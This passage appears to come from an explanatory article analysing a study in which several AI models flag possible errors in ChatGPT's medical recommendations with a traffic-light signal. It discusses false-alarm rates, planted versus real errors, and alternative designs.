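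The signal would also be less informative in ordinary use. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, a red light means an 89% chance of an error. If the AI is wrong in one case out of 20, that chance is only about 30%, so most red lights are false alarms, and physicians may learn to ignore them. A green light would still be reassuring, since only about 1% of recommendations under it would be wrong.

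Real errors may also be harder for other models to detect than planted ones. The researchers deliberately put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models had no reason to share them. When a model makes its own mistake, perhaps because a disease is rare or the case description is misleading, models with similar training may make the same mistake and give it a green light. Testing the signal on ChatGPT's own errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

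If the three models turn out to be good at finding real errors, a hospital could have the software withhold a doubtful recommendation, or have the models work out a better one before anyone sees it, instead of leaving the correction to the physician. A trial could compare that arrangement with the traffic light, using the same models and cases, to find out whether physicians add anything by interpreting the signal themselves.
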